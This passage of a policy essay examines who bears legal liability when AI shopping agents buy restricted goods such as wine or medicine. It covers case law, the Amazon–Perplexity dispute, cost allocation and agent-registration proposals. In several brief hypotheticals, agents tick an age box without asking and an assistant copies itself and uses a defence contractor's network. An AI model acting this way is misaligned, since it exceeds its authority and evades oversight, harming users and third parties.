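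However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, so a parent who wants the $15 back can't use it. Someone injured by the wrong medicine from an agent might be able to, if the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. There would be a good case for calling an agent defective if it ordered antibiotics without a prescription, but a much weaker one if it bought wine after an ordinary request from the parent's account.

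American courts may soon say more about what precautions AI companies owe the public. Blycha and colleagues describe a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's models. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A ruling on adequate safeguards could influence later claims over purchases, although this case doesn't involve shopping.

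### The bot that bought ecstasy

The best-known case of software buying something illegal is an art project. In 2014 the Swiss group !Mediengruppe Bitnik wrote a bot called the Random Darknet Shopper and gave it $100 in Bitcoin a week. Each week it bought a random item from Agora, a dark web marketplace, and had it posted to a gallery in St. Gallen, which displayed whatever arrived, including fake designer jeans, a scan of a Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy pills.

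Police seized the exhibits in January 2015, the day after the show closed. Three months later the prosecutors returned everything except the ecstasy, which they destroyed, and dropped the case against the artists. They concluded that possessing the pills was a reasonable way to provoke a public debate, and that the public interest in that debate outweighed the small danger to visitors.

The prosecutors' reasons concerned art, and the artists had publicly accepted responsibility for the bot's purchases. The case therefore did not excuse humans for what their bots buy, although people often cite it as if it had. Somebody who ran the same program at home for fun would not have had the artistic justification.

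The artists also knew that Agora sold drugs, whereas most users of a shopping agent would not know it was buying from an illegal drug seller. Under US federal law, possessing a controlled drug is a crime only if the person does so knowingly or intentionally. If a user asks an agent for "something cheap to help me sleep" and it orders a sedative from an illegal pharmacy, the user probably hasn't committed that crime while the parcel is in the post. That could change if the user opens the parcel, recognises the drug and keeps it.

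Sellers get less leeway, because many states punish selling alcohol to a minor whether or not the seller knew the buyer's age. An agent provider would generally have to intend to help an illegal sale to be liable for aiding it. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales. Justice Kagan wrote that continuing to supply dealers while knowing some would break the law was not enough. An agent provider that knows some teenagers order wine is in a similar position, unless it designs its product to help them.

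### How courts treat marketplaces

Agent providers may compare themselves to online marketplaces, which American courts have often protected. The main protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which websites generally aren't liable for what their users post.

In 2012 a Wisconsin man bought a gun through Armslist, a site that lists private gun sales, although a restraining order barred him from having one. He killed his wife and two other women. His wife's daughter sued Armslist, arguing that it had designed the site to make illegal sales easy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2019 that Section 230 blocked the case. In 2024 a federal judge in New York relied on the same law to dismiss a government lawsuit against eBay over listings for pesticides and devices that disable cars' pollution controls.

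Courts have been less consistent when a marketplace handles the goods. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery that exploded and burned a customer. Another company had supplied the battery, but Amazon had stored, packed and shipped it. A year later the Texas Supreme Court decided that Amazon was not the seller of a remote control whose battery a toddler had swallowed, because Amazon never owned the product.

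*HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019) is probably the closest case to a purchasing agent. The city had banned websites from processing bookings for holiday homes that lacked a licence. HomeAway and Airbnb argued that this made them liable for their users' listings. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the sites could publish any listing as long as they didn't complete illegal bookings. A state could presumably ban agent providers from completing an alcohol order without proof of age, since an agent that fills the basket, ticks the boxes and pays does much more than display somebody else's listing.

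### Agents that the seller never admitted

Holding a grocer responsible for orders from agents is easier to justify if the grocer can refuse those orders. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the main test of whether retailers can refuse them.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, after Perplexity declined to label its Assistant's visits so that Amazon could identify and block them. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the order Judge Maxine Chesney granted the following March. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken hacking law by continuing after Amazon told it to stop, and ordered it to destroy the data its agents had obtained from Amazon.

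The Ninth Circuit threw the order out in August, holding that the user is the one who enters Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary users. But the court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), according to a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). A provider whose agent buys wine for a teenager therefore can't use this ruling as a defence.

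The result also depended on Perplexity's design, in which only the user's own browser contacts Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) warns that an agent whose servers contact the shop directly might get a different result. That could include many agents that run in their provider's data centre.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). When that failed in September, it changed its approach. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also began telling people who sent Meta's Muse to its store that an unauthorised agent's access broke the conditions they had agreed to.

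Contract law may serve Amazon better. The appeals court noted that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles, won an appeal over hacking law in 2022 but lost on contract later that year. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

But Amazon's contract is with its customers, who could become the easiest people to pursue. The IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* suggests that targeting users may be the more legally appropriate remedy, and notes that Amazon suspended customers' accounts before changing its mind. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, worries that people could have to check whether each website permits the tools they use. Van Loo (2026) argues in *Consumer Agents* that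 businesses have long used lawsuits and technical barriers to stifle tools that would help their customers.

A ban on agents in a grocer's terms would do little to keep wine from a 19-year-old. It gives the grocer a claim against the parent who used the agent for breaking the terms, but the liquor regulator would still treat the sale as the grocer's. If the agent looks like an ordinary browser, the grocer can't choose to ask it for better evidence than it asks of other customers. A provider that hides its agent takes that choice away from the seller and should bear more of the blame when the sale is illegal.

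### Four ways to allocate the blame

Legislators could make the seller, the user or the agent provider answer for an illegal purchase, or divide responsibility according to which check failed.

Making the seller fully liable is the simplest option and the closest to current law. The regulator knows who the grocer is, and the grocer can choose couriers who check ID. In the wine example, however, the grocer saw a normal order from a long-standing customer. If every such order risked a fine, some grocers would improve their ID checks at the door, but others would block agents, and adults who depend on agents would lose out.

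The parent arguably shares the blame, having linked the card, let everybody in the house use the assistant and never excluded alcohol. But the parent didn't ask for the wine and may not have known that the assistant could buy it. Making parents liable would lead a few to be more careful, but most would learn about the risk only after such a purchase. It would also give agent providers little reason to stop allowing alcohol by default.

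The agent provider can fairly be held liable for what the conversation revealed, such as the 19-year-old's age, but a bare request for red wine would have given it no sign that the buyer was underage. If providers were liable in both cases, they would probably ban alcohol, as OpenAI already does. People can also run freely downloadable agents on their own computers, and then there may be no provider to sue.

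Dividing responsibility by the check that failed would give different answers to different versions of the same story:

| What went wrong | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The 19-year-old gave their age and the assistant ordered anyway | Agent provider |
| The assistant ticked "I am over 21" without asking anyone | Agent provider |
| The grocer asked for no proof and put no age label on the parcel | Grocer |
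| The courier skipped the ID scan on a labelled parcel | Delivery company |
| The parent approved the bottle for the 19-year-old | Parent |
| The 19-year-old used the parent's PIN, then an older sibling's licence at the door | The 19-year-old |

This is the fairest of the four, but somebody has to establish what happened. The provider holds the conversation, the grocer holds the order and the delivery company holds the scan. None of them will want to produce a record of its own mistake. A rule like the EU's could help by letting a court presume that a company's check failed if the company won't produce the evidence. That would encourage companies to keep conversations for longer, which would reduce privacy.

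### What prevention costs

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. An example with invented figures shows how this works for wine and where it can mislead.

Assume that household agents place 10,000 alcohol orders a year with one grocer, that people under 21 place 500 of them, and that each illegal sale causes $200 of harm. Three precautions are available:

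- Users could lock alcohol in the assistant's settings. This takes $5 worth of time in each of 2,000 households, and stops 100 of the 500 orders because most people do it badly or not at all.
- The agent provider could ask for fresh proof of age on the account holder's phone. This costs 50 cents an order and stops 300.
- The grocer could pay for an ID scan at the door. This costs $2 an order and stops 450.

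| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Illegal sales left | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 500 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Users' settings | $10,000 | 400 | $80,000 | $90,000 |
| Proof on the phone | $5,000 | 200 | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| ID scan at the door | $20,000 | 50 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Phone and door together | $24,400 | 20 | $4,000 | $28,400 |

The agent provider prevents each illegal sale most cheaply, at about $17, compared with $44 for the grocer and $100 for users. But if the provider alone were liable, the grocer would have no financial reason to pay for ID scans, and the total would be $45,000. Making the grocer alone liable brings it down to $30,000. Using both checks is best, though only just. (The last row assumes that the door scan catches nine in ten of the orders that get past the phone, and that the grocer doesn't scan the 300 orders that never arrive.)

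The grocer might reach the best result without any further law. The phone check would save it $6,600, which is $6,000 in liability for 30 illegal sales and $600 in scans. The check costs the provider $5,000, so the grocer could pay for it and still come out ahead. They would need a contract to do this. In-assistant checkout already involves one, or something close to it, but a grocer has no contract with the provider of a browser agent and may not know that an agent is there. The case for making the agent provider directly liable is therefore much stronger for browser agents.

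Working out which check failed also costs money. If investigating each of the last 20 sales cost $100, the $2,000 bill would exceed the $1,600 saved by having two checks instead of one. For a bottle of wine, it would be more sensible to fine the grocer and let the grocer recover the money from whoever was at fault. For an illegal gun sale, a full investigation is worth the expense.

The answer depends on the assumed harm. If that harm is $100 a sale, the total is $25,000 when only one company checks, whichever it is, and $26,400 when both do. Nobody has measured the real figures for purchases by agents.

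### Registering or certifying agents

Liability works only if somebody can find the person responsible. *How to Count AIs* proposes A-corps, which would tie each agent to a registered entity. It opens with a story about how hard it could become to trace responsibility. A user lets an assistant improve the home internet connection, and it creates 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Every company denies responsibility, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the plan.

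*How to Count AIs* separates "thin" identity, which connects an agent's act to a human, from "thick" identity, which distinguishes one AI from another so that the law can reward or punish the AI itself. The paper proposes a legal entity called an A-corp, which would own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Its acts would count legally only if they carried its digital certificate. Its human owners could also be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

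For a bottle of wine or a packet of antibiotics, thin identity is enough. Punishing the AI is difficult in practice because an A-corp with $50 in its account can't pay for much harm, and its owner could let it fail and register another. Requiring insurance or a deposit would solve this, but it would also make small agents more expensive to run. The paper proposes legal mandates on the grounds that voluntary registration probably won't be enough. It also discusses the objection that A-corps could help AIs accumulate wealth and power, which is a large risk to take in order to trace grocery orders.

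*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyzes the access dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, not liability. In its economic model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each decide how much to invest before they know how they will divide the gains. If the platform can block any agent, users and providers invest too little, because the platform can shut them out or demand a share once the work is done. If users have an unconditional right to use agents, providers spend too little on safety, because other people bear some of the damage.

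They propose certification as a compromise. The platform couldn't refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent was certified as meeting standards such as explicit authorisation, an audit trail and a way for the user to withdraw permission. The platform could still refuse uncertified agents. In their simulations, certification loses less value than either extreme, but they present the simulations as illustrations, and the numbers depend on assumed values.

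Under the model, platforms should also have more control where the risks to third parties are large, as they seem to be with restricted goods. A wine shop should be free to refuse even a certified agent, or to make it hand over to a human for the age check, while a shoe shop would need a better reason. The definition of a delegation right also helps with the family account, because the right belongs to the account holder and covers only what that person may already do. An order that the 19-year-old places for themselves isn't an exercise of the parent's right, although the grocer would have no way of knowing who placed it.

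Blycha and colleagues propose the most ambitious scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Each agent would be a registered legal object tied to an identified person or company. Signed legal terms would be attached to the agent, and software would evaluate them whenever it acted. Those terms could include the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. In principle, the system could stop a delivery of wine to a dry county in Arkansas, or the onion contract that Anthropic's agents nearly made. The owner could also withdraw the agent's authority immediately.

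This works best for rules that software can read, such as a county boundary. It is much less suited to deciding whether a seller took "all reasonable steps", which courts decide after hearing the facts. Someone would also have to translate the law correctly and keep the translation up to date, and a mistake would spread to every agent that relied on it. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and participants outside the framework among the limits, and testing in practice among the open questions.

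Participants who stay outside the framework are a problem for all three proposals. Registration exposes an agent to refusals and lawsuits, which an unregistered browser agent avoids by looking like a human customer. Honest providers therefore need something in return for registering. Zhang and Xu's guaranteed access is the most promising offer, because it would give providers that want their agents to work on large shopping sites a reason to register.

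For alcohol, certification would be most useful if it showed that the agent reliably stops for proof of age. The certifying body could test this the way Virginia tests delivery apps, by having underage decoys order wine through the agent, and suspend the certificate if too many of the orders were delivered.
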